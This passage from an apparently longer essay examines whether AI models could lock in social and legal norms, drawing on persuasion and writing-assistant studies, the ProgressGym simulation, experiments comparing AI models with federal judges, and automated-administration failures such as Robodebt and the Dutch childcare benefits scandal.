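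Both co-writing experiments measured opinions soon after the task, so they can't show whether the shift lasts. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) gives some evidence that such shifts can last. Participants discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to make their judgements stricter or more lenient, and the effect was larger two weeks later than on the day of the discussion. The effects were very large, at more than one standard deviation at the follow-up, but only 53 people took part, so the size needs confirming.

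A model persuades people less when they suspect it favours the opposing party. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic question on which they disagreed with most economists. Some first read that its training data favoured sources from the opposing party, and this made the model less persuasive. Warnings may have failed with autocomplete because its suggestions look like help with a sentence, whereas people can recognise and resist a chatbot's open argument.

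In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers told the model which view to promote. An ordinary model that leans slightly towards the norms of its training period would presumably have a smaller effect on each user, though it would reach far more people.

### Ordinary help that makes people sound alike

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested models that had not been told to slant their writing. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another version from the participant's rating, notes or full paragraph, and the participant could edit it until it reflected their opinion. Participants edited the AI version only 23% of the time, mostly in minor ways, and preferred the AI version in 63% of cases.

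About 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing which were which. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made writers seem 7.8 points more confident, 4.5 points more extreme and 9.6 points more optimistic, but 3.7 points less angry. They also made writers seem richer and better educated. On 22 of 29 measures, readers' impressions were more uniform for the AI versions than for the writers' own paragraphs. Writers who sounded unsure in their own paragraphs seemed 18.3 points more confident in the AI versions, while those who already sounded sure gained 2.6 points.

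This uniformity differs from the lock-in risk described in the 2021 papers. The models made people on both sides sound more extreme rather than pulling everyone towards one side, and that could help a movement as easily as its opponents. The loss of anger is closer to the original worry, and Röttger and colleagues suggest that muted emotion could weaken mobilization around real grievances. All three models distorted impressions in nearly the same directions, so switching to another company's product would hardly help.

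The distortion also affects readers. In a separate test with 7,996 people, the AI versions of paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further than the writers' originals did. The gap was 2.87 points when the AI had changed the impression a lot, but there was no difference when the change was small.

An operator can correct some of this without changing the model's weights, though a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance reduced the exaggeration only from 7.4 to 6.2 points, which could be chance. A more effective method was to have the model write several drafts and use two scoring models, trained on the readers' ratings, to pick the one closest to the writer's own stance. This cut the exaggeration to 3.4 points. It also made the drafts sound less confident and less clear, and the share of writers who preferred the AI version fell from 58.9% to 48.8%, so a company that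 sells writing software has little reason to use this method.

### Whether the norms would have changed anyway

A model can only lock in a norm that would otherwise have changed. Many norms have changed, as the abolition of slavery shows, but we can't observe how chatbots would have affected those changes. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, therefore built a simulation. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, nearly all of it in English, including books, laws and newspapers. For each of nine centuries, they trained two sizes of Llama 3, an openly available model from Meta, on that century's writing. The resulting 18 models stand in for the people of their time. The researchers used 5,104 questions about morals and worldviews to summarize each model's values as 19 numbers.

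The simulation then moves forward one century at a time and sets three tests for methods of training an AI model:

- In the "follow" test, the AI model learns from the preferences of each century's stand-in and has to match its values.
- In the "predict" test, it gets the same information but scores higher for resembling the values of later centuries.
- In the "coevolve" test, the stand-in also learns from the AI model's output, so influence runs both ways. The score depends on how far the simulated people still develop as real people did.

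The score for the follow test is

U = Σₙ ⟨φ(ŝₙ), φ(θₙ)⟩

where φ(ŝₙ) is the list of 19 numbers for century n's stand-in and φ(θₙ) is the list for the AI model at that point. Each term measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction and is at most 1, so nine centuries could give at most 9.

The team compared two approaches. "Lifelong" methods retrain the model on each century's preferences as they arrive. "Extrapolative" methods train it on a forecast. If ωₙ stands for the preferences recorded in century n, a simple forecast continues the latest change in a straight line:

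ω̃ₙ₊₁ = 2ωₙ − ωₙ₋₁

Neither approach was consistently better. With DPO, a standard training technique, lifelong retraining did slightly better at following (7.03 against 6.95 for the best extrapolative method) and predicting (31.7 against 31.3), while extrapolation did better in the coevolve test (39.0 against 36.7). With RLHF, another technique, extrapolation was clearly ahead at following and predicting, but in the coevolve test it damaged the models so badly that they could no longer follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive. They also found that the stand-ins reproduced historical trends in values only to a limited extent, which is unsurprising because each began as a modern model.

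ProgressGym therefore provides little evidence about the danger that motivated it. Every method in the comparison retrains the model each century, so the results can't show how much a fixed model slows change in the simulated society. Steps of a hundred years are also far too long to represent software that an office might keep for five. The coevolve test does at least specify the comparison that would settle the question, between two populations that differ only in whether a fixed model advises them.

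Without such evidence, the third assumption has to be judged norm by norm. Singular "they" kept spreading after 2021 as language models spread too, but nobody knows whether it would have spread faster without them. Norms with well-organised supporters and wide press coverage seem fairly safe, because new models will learn about them and users will complain about models that don't. A norm just forming among people who write little online is more at risk.

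### Revising a written list of principles

A good reply to these concerns is that a developer that has written down a model's values can revise them in a day, faster than any profession changes its habits. An office can act even sooner by adding a line to its standing instructions telling the model to write "they" for a claimant whose gender it doesn't know. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues assumed that updating a model required new training data, but this is no longer true for norms that fit into a sentence.

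Editing the list doesn't change models already in use. If the developer uses its constitution in training, a revision takes effect only in the next version, and an office that stays on the old version keeps using a model with the old values. Instructions to the model take effect immediately but are less reliable, as the failed attempt to stop models from exaggerating people's opinions showed. They work best for specific word choices and worst for tone or emphasis, which carry much of a norm's influence.

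The stronger objection is that somebody also has to decide on a revision. Norms in language usually change from below. People start to use a word differently, others copy them, and the authorities catch up later. When Merriam-Webster made "they" its word of the year in 2019, huge numbers of people were already using it as a singular pronoun without needing permission. If much of a society's writing passes through a few models, people who want a new usage accepted also have to persuade the employees who maintain the lists. Those employees may prefer to wait until the norm is no longer controversial, by which time the movement behind it has already won.

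The same arrangement lets a company change norms faster than the public wants. The shifts in Grok and in OpenAI's main model reached users without any vote or debate. Because decisions about norms are concentrated in the company, it can change a norm quickly or keep it fixed.

Bowman proposed that outside standards bodies gather the public's views and turn them into constitutions that developers would be required, or at least have reason, to adopt. This would give people outside the companies a formal way to request changes. They would also need to show how models had behaved until then, which can be difficult. The audit comparing two versions of Grok relied on conversations saved in February because nobody could query Grok 3 by the time of the comparison.

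## Whether AI in the courts would slow change in the law

Courts turn some changes in social norms into binding rules. In common law countries they can do so without waiting for the legislature, because the common law is made up of rules that judges have developed by deciding cases. In England, the United States and many former British colonies, it still governs much of contract and of tort, the law on harm that people cause one another outside any contract. Judges normally follow precedent, the earlier rulings of higher courts. An AI model that followed precedent more strictly than judges do would keep old rules in force longer. But AI also makes lawsuits cheaper, and more lawsuits give courts more chances to change the rules.

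### How judges change a rule

A trial judge who dislikes a precedent can't abolish it but can "distinguish" it by finding a difference in the new facts that means the old rule doesn't apply. The losing side may then appeal. If the higher court rejects the distinction, the old rule stands. If it approves, lower courts have an exception to apply, and lawyers start to argue that their own clients fall under it. After enough exceptions, a court may abandon the rule.

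Manufacturers' liability changed in this way. In 1842 an English court decided that the driver of a defective mail coach couldn't sue the man who had agreed to maintain it, because the two had no contract. New York's highest court made an exception for a mislabelled poison in 1852, then extended it to a painter's scaffold in 1882 and a restaurant's coffee urn in 1909. In 1916 it decided a Buick owner's suit over a collapsed wheel, holding that a manufacturer owes care to the users of any product that carelessness would make dangerous, which left little of the old rule.

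Change in the law through the courts needs a supply of disputes, some judges willing to depart from precedent, losers who appeal, and a higher court that sometimes agrees with the departure. AI could affect all four.

### Crootof's argument for lock-in

Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, argued that AI would weaken this process, and called the result "technological–legal lock-in". She was concerned with mixed arrangements, in which a program advises a judge as a law clerk would, or decides small claims and leaves appeals to a human. She did not expect machines to replace judges soon.

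The argument starts from the premise that judges do more than apply rules. They live in the society whose norms they apply, so their reading of a phrase such as "reasonable expectation of privacy" shifts as people's expectations do. Turning law into software settles in advance many questions that a judge would answer case by case. A police officer can decide at every stop whether to follow the letter of the law or its intent, but a program repeats the choice its programmers made. Crootof cites an experiment in which groups of programmers automated enforcement of New York speed limits. For the same driving, programs that followed the letter of the law issued 498 tickets on average, while those that followed its intent issued 1.5.

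Bureaucratic inertia and lobbying by the groups that benefit from such choices could make a program as hard to change as a statute. It may even be harder, because people are less likely to notice a rule inside a program than a law passed by a legislature. Crootof compares this with the highways and railway lines that American communities built after 1948 to keep neighbourhoods segregated. These still have that effect, and many people now attribute the segregation to choice.

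The next premise is that programs don't update themselves. Amazon once built a recruitment program that learned to mark women down from data on the company's past hiring. Courts would have to retrain their systems regularly, and Crootof expects them to fall behind unless someone requires and funds the updates. Since 2019, frequent new versions and retrieval have weakened this premise, though less so for open standards such as reasonableness.

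Crootof doubts that a judge who reviews the program's output would notice when it has become outdated. An invented example illustrates why. A court uses a model to decide whether landlords gave tenants reasonable notice before entering their homes. The model accepts a few hours' notice because older judgments did, but over ten years people come to expect two days. The reviewing judge is there to override occasional errors, but the model now gets ordinary cases wrong, and each one looks like thousands of others that nobody overrode. The judge may also have used the model for so long that its way of framing the question seems the only possible one. Judges who rarely decide such cases unaided lose practice and come to trust the model too much, and they may face more criticism for rejecting its advice than for accepting it.

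AI in the courts could plausibly slow change in the law, but the parties may counteract this. A tenant with a good lawyer, for example, will tell the judge that expectations have changed and bring evidence. Such changes are much more likely to go unnoticed in small claims, where many people have no lawyer and few appeal.

Crootof concedes that a society may want to bind itself, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast, and as countries do when they accept constitutions and treaties that are hard to alter. Judges might become more inventive within fixed limits, as poets sometimes do when writing sonnets. But she is concerned about who decides what to lock in. Often a company that profits from the system decides, and even an elected legislature would be favouring its own voters over later ones.

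### Natural updating and standardized justice

Crootof took part of this argument from Re and Solow-Niederman's *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), which describes how judges change without anyone planning it, a process they call "natural updating". Each judge ages and has new experiences, and the bench changes as judges retire, die or move to other careers. The US Supreme Court, for example, seemed to revise its views immediately after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and again after the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib became public.

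An AI judge might go through such events unchanged until somebody updated it. People would have to agree on the update, and engineers would have to put it in a form the system could use. Re and Solow-Niederman find it unclear how to weigh the loss of gradual cultural change against deliberate revision, and they don't claim that the result must be worse. Deliberate revision at least has an author whom others can criticise, but somebody has to decide on it first, as with a developer's written principles.

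They also expect AI to change what people want from courts. They distinguish "equitable justice", which relies on discretion and moral judgement, from "codified justice", which prioritizes standardization. AI suits codified justice because it is cheap and appears impartial, and the more people see of codified justice, the more they regard a judge's discretion as a defect. Lawmakers might then rewrite the law so that AI can apply it more easily. For example, murder in some American jurisdictions requires a "malignant heart", which is hard to measure, and a legislature could replace that phrase with elements that a program can check. Judges with less discretion would have less influence, and different people might want to become judges.

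If legislatures replaced open phrases with measurable tests, that would be a change in the law, perhaps a large one, and so not stagnation in the ordinary sense. But it could make later change considerably harder. An open phrase allows courts to follow public opinion without overruling anything. Once a measurable test had replaced it, legislatures would have to pass a new statute each time opinion shifted.

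### Two experiments with federal judges

Both arguments rest on the assumption that a model would depart from the law less often than a judge. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago have tested this twice, each time by giving models a case that US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a simulated appeal that thirty-one judges had already decided. The appeal was based on a real prosecution at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In a comment written with a federal judge, Rapoport explains that the model and the judges received the same packet, which contained the facts, the briefs, and summaries of the statute and of the lower court's opinion. The packet came in four versions because the experiment varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision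 agreed with precedent.

Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students in the earlier experiment behaved much like the model. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, but none worked. They concluded that it was a "formalist", a judge who applies the rules and disregards everything else.

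*Silicon Formalism* (2026), their second paper, used newer models and a more technical question. It repeated an experiment by Klerman and Spamann (2024), in which 61 federal judges decided a fictitious case about a car accident. The judges had to imagine sitting in either Wyoming or South Dakota and choose between the laws of Kansas and Nebraska. The accident happened in one of those states, and both parties lived in the other. Wyoming has a clear rule that courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a flexible standard that favors the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, here the state where the parties lived. The materials also made either the plaintiff or the defendant more sympathetic.

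GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct law 100% of the time. The judges did so 52% of the time, about the same as random guessing between the two possible answers. Klerman and Spamann report that the judges followed the law about 77% of the time in Wyoming, where the rule was clear, and less than half the time in South Dakota. This time, the judges did not favour the more sympathetic party, so it is uncertain how much sympathy sways judges in general.

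Posner doesn't take these scores as proof that models judge better. In an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he noted that the models resembled the students and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He explained that models learn from the "official story" of the law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, which leaves out much of what influences judges.

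### What following the law shows about changing it

The experiments count every departure from the law as an error. As *Silicon Formalism* acknowledges, a flexible standard gives judges some discretion, so some of those "errors" may have been legitimate judgement. One might naturally conclude that judges depart from the law to improve it, and that a model that never did so would leave the law unchanged.

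The details of the accident case suggest that AI could instead speed up change in the law. Spamann and Klerman (2023) report with some surprise, in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, that judges who were supposed to apply South Dakota's modern standard tended to apply the older place-of-accident rule, which held the reform back. A model that applied the new standard every time would have brought the reform to litigants sooner.

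The same standard also shows the danger. American courts used the place-of-accident rule for generations. In 1963, New York's highest court heard the case of a passenger hurt in a crash in Ontario, where the law barred passengers from suing their drivers. The driver and passenger were both from New York, and the court applied New York law instead. Many other states then abandoned the old rule. A model that scored 100% by the standards of 1962 would have applied Ontario law and dismissed the claim. So a model that strictly follows the law helps a reform spread once a higher court or a legislature has adopted it, but does not help get it adopted.

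A departure can grow into a rule only if the judge states a reason that fits other cases. A judge who is lenient because a defendant seems likeable, and doesn't say so in the opinion, leaves nothing for the next court to build on. Without departures like that, the law would develop just as fast and treat people more equally. Neither experiment measured how often judges who depart state a reason that fits other cases.

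Both experiments also gave the decision-maker settled law and asked for a decision under it. Neither included an argument that the law itself had become unjust, which a lawyer in a real test case would make. A current model might well accept such an argument if the court's instructions allowed it to.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) provides a little indirect evidence about how models treat unusual legal views. Three examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 answers from the Thai bar examination. On the answers where one examiner disagreed with the other two, none of the models reproduced the minority reading. Many legal reforms begin as minority readings, so this result is a reason to worry that AI in the courts would slow change in the law. However, marking an exam is a different task from deciding a case, and 15 answers are very few.

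However, models from different companies can disagree sharply. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five models gave 158,388 pieces of advice on whether to break a contract when a more profitable opportunity comes along and the other side can be fully compensated. GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 3.9% of the time. Some disagreement would survive on questions that the law leaves open if courts used several models. But if all courts used the same one, a change of supplier could shift outcomes across the country without any court giving a reason.

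### The case for faster change

In *Hyperlaw*, Thompson (2026) argues that AI will speed up legal change in at least some fields. The argument concerns lawyers more than judges. Courts change precedents when cases give them the opportunity, so the pace of legal change depends on how many disputes arise and how many go to trial, both of which AI affects.

In Thompson's example, Quincy buys a used van from Genevieve. They can pay a lawyer to write a detailed contract that states who pays if the battery dies, or they can sign a short one and leave any dispute to the courts. AI makes detailed contracts cheaper, which prevents disputes. Thompson calls this the "contracting effect". But AI also makes lawsuits cheaper, so a vague contract is less risky to sign. This is the "litigation effect". Which effect is larger depends on which cost falls by the greater percentage.

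Once a dispute exists, cheaper litigation makes a trial more likely. Let J be the compensation a court would order, p Quincy's estimate of his chance of winning, q Genevieve's estimate of the same chance, and c_Q and c_G what a trial would cost each of them. Quincy accepts no less than pJ − c_Q, and Genevieve pays no more than qJ + c_G. They can settle only if

(p − q)J ≤ c_Q + c_G

Suppose, with invented figures, that J is $10,000, Quincy puts his chance of winning at 60%, Genevieve puts it at 40%, and a trial would cost each of them $1,500. Quincy will then accept $4,500 or more and Genevieve will pay up to $5,500, so they can settle. If AI halves the cost of a trial, Quincy will want at least $5,250 and Genevieve will offer at most $4,750, so they will go to court.

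The prediction is clearest for tort law. People who collide on a road have no contract to improve, so only the litigation effect applies. The common law took decades to adjust to railways and assembly lines, and Thompson thinks tort law might adjust to self-driving cars in a decade or less. In contract and property law, the two effects oppose each other, so the law could change faster or slower.

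There is good evidence that legal work is getting cheaper. Thompson cites studies in which AI made people 12% to 32% faster at legal tasks and raised law students' productivity by as much as 130%. In a 2026 survey covering 27 countries, 40% of lawyers worked in offices that use AI, up from 22% a year earlier. It is still a prediction that cheaper legal work will lead to many more lawsuits, and that courts will change more precedents as a result. Thompson points out that courts might respond to a surge in cases by raising filing fees or narrowing the right to sue.

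The prediction also assumes that judges keep deciding cases as they do now. If courts relied on a predictable model, Quincy and Genevieve could both find out in advance roughly how it would decide. Suppose they agreed that Quincy had a 50% chance of winning. Even with the cheaper trial, Quincy would then accept as little as $4,250 and Genevieve would pay up to $5,750, so they would settle and the case would never reach a judge. Blass writes in *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* that automated judging would probably change how people use the courts. A more consistent model could therefore reduce the number of trials as well as departures from precedent.

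### An example with invented numbers

Crootof's argument is mainly about how judges decide, and Thompson's about how many cases they get. A simple calculation combines them. Let N be the number of cases that courts in one field decide each year, d the share in which the judge departs from precedent, a the share of those departures that the loser appeals, and s the share of those appeals in which the higher court adopts the departure. The number of new rules per year is then

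R = N × d × a × s

All the figures below are invented, and s is always one in five.

| Situation | Cases a year | Share departing | Departures | Share appealed | Appeals | New rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 10% | 20 | 4 |
| Cheaper lawsuits, judges unchanged | 15,000 | 2% | 300 | 10% | 30 | 6 |
| Cheaper lawsuits, judges rely on a model | 15,000 | 1% | 150 | 10% | 15 | 3 |
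| The same, with cheaper appeals | 15,000 | 1% | 150 | 15% | 22.5 | 4.5 |
| The same, but the model hardly ever departs | 15,000 | 0.1% | 15 | 15% | 2.25 | 0.45 |

If departures become half as common, the number of cases has to double to make up for it, unless the appeal rate rises too. A 50% rise in cases is too small by itself, but it is just enough if the appeal rate also rises by 50%. Cheaper litigation can plausibly offset a moderate fall in departures, but not the fall in the last row, which would require 20 times as many cases if the appeal rate stayed at 10%.

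The table leaves out appeals in which the trial judge followed precedent and the loser asks the higher court to change the rule. Suppose losers bring such appeals after 1% of the decisions that follow precedent, and the higher court agrees in 2% of those appeals. Before AI, this would add about two new rules a year, for a total of six. In the third row it would add about three, also for a total of six, so the slowdown would disappear. Even in the last row, the total would be about 3.4 rather than 0.45.

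The pace of change then depends largely on the higher court. If its judges relied on the same model and accepted new arguments half as often, the third row's total would fall from six to three. If they never accepted any, no number of lawsuits would change the law. A model that decides first-instance cases strictly therefore poses a limited risk as long as appeals are affordable and independent-minded judges hear them. The risk is much greater if appellate judges also take their view of the law from the model. Where people rarely appeal, as with many small claims, an old rule could last a long time under any of these assumptions.

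### How far AI decides disputes in late 2026

A majority of US federal judges use AI tools in some capacity, according to surveys that Posner cited in the lecture, but AI appears to decide few court cases itself. In one well-known example, Judge Kevin Newsom of a federal appeals court asked a model whether putting in a ground-level trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, but the answer did not determine the outcome. Newsom sees such models as evidence of how people ordinarily use words, and in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* he opposes asking them to answer the question the court must decide. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) go further in *Generative Misinterpretation*, arguing that models aren't yet fit for use in judges' chambers even as aids to interpretation.

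The best-known example of a machine deciding small claims, Estonia's AI judge, is largely a myth. In 2019, Crootof and many others repeated a press report that an Estonian team was designing one for claims of up to €7,000, but Estonia's Ministry of Justice said in 2022 that it was not developing one. Datzov's *AI Jurisprudence* (2024) does refer to the first automated adjudicators in courts around the world. In June 2026, the Supreme Court of India issued draft regulations on AI, which Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* (2026) contrasts with the scattered guidance from courts elsewhere.

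Private arbitration has gone further. The parties to a dispute agree to have it settled outside court, and they can choose a machine to decide it. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI platform for this, starting with construction disputes that need no oral hearing, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft decision. *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025) was written by the makers of a rival product, Arbitrus, who are selling it. The paper claims that Arbitrus performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000.

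Courts can still refuse to enforce the results. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an award because the arbitrator relied too heavily on AI. Law360's *3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 AI was leading to changes in arbitration rules and more challenges to awards.

Arbitration could slow the common law even if the AI's decisions were excellent. Most awards are confidential, and they don't bind later courts, so a dispute that goes to arbitration can't change a precedent. Gandall and colleagues predict that mass private arbitration will gradually outcompete the public courts. If cheap AI arbitration drew away a third of the 15,000 cases in the example, the courts would be back to 10,000, and any fall in departures would slow change with no extra cases to offset it. Contract disputes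 are the most likely to move, because the parties can agree to arbitration when they sign. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car has usually signed nothing, so that case can still go to court.

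## How automated administration hardens rules

Most legal decisions about ordinary people come from tax offices, benefits offices and immigration departments. Few people contest these decisions, so they rarely reach a judge with the power to change the rule. Agencies have used computers for this work since the 1960s. Most of the programs were far simpler than a language model, but like a fixed model they kept applying the same rule until somebody changed them. Their record is good evidence on whether automation makes rules harder to change.

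### From a statute to an automated decision

Suppose a housing act gives less help to people who "live together as a household". Before an agency automates the decision, its lawyers interpret the phrase to mean people who share meals and expenses. The agency has no data on meals, so the programmer writes a test that checks whether two people have the same registered address. The program applies this test to every claim, so it counts two lodgers at the same address as a household even if they have never spoken to each other. Some years later, the agency's letters and staff training all refer to the address test. Officials answer complaints by checking whether the program applied the test correctly, so few of them have any reason to reread the act.

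The agency could instead train a model on its past decisions. If busy officials had used an address test as a shortcut, the model would learn it from the outcomes, even if nobody had written it down. The test would also be harder to correct, because no single line of code would contain it.

### How discretion moved to system designers

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) follow two Dutch agencies through this change. The officials who awarded student grants once had great freedom. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, phoned students to ask how they were doing, and could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One department head saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education.

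Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Each automated step needed standardised input from the step before it, so officials had less and less room for judgement. By the early 1980s, they mostly pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a 1986 act set out the assessment in detail, the computer decided applications alone, and an official looked at one only if the student objected.

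Speeding fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990, a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge could each consider the circumstances, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing. Under the new system, a camera photographed the number plate and a computer sent a fixed fine. The law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign. In both agencies, parliament had changed the law to suit automated processing, much as Re and Solow-Niederman later expected legislatures to do for AI judges.

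Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion moved to the system designers, lawyers and IT experts who decide how to define vague terms and which databases to connect. For example, designers built one reading of the travel expenses rules into the student finance software, and an administrative court later rejected it. Their reading applied to every student, while an official who misread the rules affected only the students whose cases he or she handled. There was never an explicit political debate about whether this transfer of power was desirable.

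The automated system had advantages. Its decisions couldn't depend on whether an official happened to see an applicant arrive by car. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in which legal quality improved greatly when software fully supported a decision. Most of the remaining errors arose where the software covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too much. Bovens and Zouridis call the main danger "digital rigidity", meaning that facts that matter to a just decision get lost because the program has no place for them.

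### Rules that change in the coding

Programmers can also change a rule without noticing. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) describes how programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another denied it to pregnant women. Some errors favoured claimants, such as a rule that gave food stamps to college students who worked too few hours to qualify. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the system's launch to 7.4% a year later, when the national rate was 5.5%.

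Citron attributes such mistakes partly to programmers, who rarely know benefits law and like yes-or-no questions. Federal law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions, so a programmer might be tempted to code only the three-month limit. Florida law entitled relatives to apply on a child's behalf, but the mandatory online form had no option for them, and caseworkers couldn't override its menu.

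The Colorado errors were hard to detect and slow to correct. A claimant who was refused couldn't tell whether the program had the wrong facts or the wrong rule, and Citron notes that hearing officers tend to assume that the computer is right. Newspapers reported the problem with cancer patients in May 2005, but it was not corrected until March 2007. In the meantime, caseworkers entered fictitious data to work around the system's errors. Citron suspects that many of the invalid rules would have stayed hidden if the system had failed less spectacularly.

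Colorado eventually corrected the rules, so this was prolonged error more than lock-in. Citron reports that IT specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefits policies that would be difficult and expensive to automate. This practice may have a more lasting effect, because a policy dropped before adoption leaves no incorrect rule for anyone to find.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Under Australian law, many benefits were assessed by the fortnight, and recipients reported their earnings for each one. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and used this average as the person's earnings for every fortnight. If the average was higher than the reported earnings and the person didn't prove it wrong, the scheme treated the difference as undeclared income and calculated a debt.

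For someone who had reported everything correctly, the false debt was

D = Σₜ [b(yₜ) − b(Y/26)]

where b(y) is the benefit payable at an income of y, yₜ is the person's actual income in fortnight t, Y is the annual income, and the sum covers the fortnights on benefits. Suppose, with invented figures, that the full benefit is $500 and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150. Someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job and correctly receives $500 for each of the other 13 fortnights. The average over the year is $1,000, and at that income the benefit would have been only $75. The program therefore demands 13 × $425 = $5,525 from a person who owes nothing. The method worked for people with steady incomes, but many people need benefits precisely because their income isn't steady.

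Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the robodebt scheme's unlawful debts at $1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people. The scheme grew very fast, and by the weeks before Christmas 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*.

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the legislation. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where recipients could challenge their debts, repeatedly ruled against averaging. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that neither these rulings nor several inquiries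 by oversight bodies stopped the scheme.

When a recipient won a case, the department could accept the ruling and keep applying the scheme to everyone else. It did not appeal the rulings to a higher level, where a decision would have been public and harder to ignore. The government had also counted the expected recoveries in its budget, so officials who stopped the scheme would have had to explain the shortfall. In September 2024, a public service investigation found that a former head of the department had misrepresented legal advice and delayed telling the minister that averaging was unlawful.

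A recipient's test case in the Federal Court finally forced the government to change the scheme. In November 2019, the government conceded the case and announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone. In 2020, it settled a class action and reduced the existing debts to zero. The official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a description that Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

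### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and checks their entitlement later. For years, if parents had not paid their full share of the costs, or couldn't prove they had, officials demanded the whole year's allowance back, often tens of thousands of euros. Officials read the law as ruling out a smaller repayment, and the country's highest administrative court agreed.

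In 2013, the Dutch tax office added a model that scored applications by risk. The model had learned from past applications to predict which new ones were likely to contain errors, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Reports describe the model as self-learning, and *Governing AI Decision-Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) calls the tax office's machine-learning systems "adaptive". In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had unlawfully used applicants' Dutch or non-Dutch nationality as an indicator of risk.

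Engstrom (2024) writes in *The Automated State* that an automated system wrongly accused 20,000 families of fraud. The government's compensation scheme has since recognised roughly twice that many parents as victims. But the software was only partly responsible. Many of the families came under suspicion because officials investigated a childcare agency and stopped the allowance for all its clients, and officials were already demanding full repayment before the risk model existed.

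In March 2017, a lawyer inside the tax office warned that it had acted wrongly in one of these investigations and should compensate the parents. The national ombudsman made a similar recommendation in August 2017. The office continued as before, under political pressure to be tough on fraud and with court rulings supporting it. In October 2019, the administrative court reversed its position and held that the law did allow officials to reclaim a proportionate amount. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that ministers, officials, parliament and the courts had all contributed to the injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

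### What was rigid in each case

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | July 2015 to November 2019 | Risk model from 2013; full repayment from earlier, until October 2019 |
| People wronged | More than 400,000 | At least 20,000 families |
| Role of the software | Calculated the debts | Helped choose whom to investigate |
| Warning from inside | Department lawyers, late 2014 | Tax office lawyer, March 2017 |
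| Warning from outside | Tribunal rulings from 2017 | Ombudsman, August 2017 |
| What kept it running | Budgeted savings; rulings that affected only one person | Pressure to fight fraud; a court that upheld full repayment |
| What ended it | A test case that the government conceded | A reversal by the court, then a parliamentary inquiry |

The code was probably the easiest part to change in either country. A programmer could have removed the averaging step from Robodebt quickly, but the scheme lasted nearly three years after it had become a public controversy. Likewise, only two of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations are about automated decision-making itself, and they include publishing the algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. Many others concern staff and procedures. The Commission wanted managers to have a process for answering criticism from front-line staff,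 legal advice to accompany new proposals to cabinet ministers, and senior officials to hear about important tribunal rulings. It also wanted first-instance rulings published, so that a ruling in one person's favour could help others.

Automation still made matters worse in Australia. Staff had previously checked discrepancies by contacting employers, which was slow but produced the actual fortnightly figures. The program removed that step and sent letters much faster than the tribunal could hear appeals, so the unlawful shortcut affected hundreds of thousands of people before any court ruled on it.

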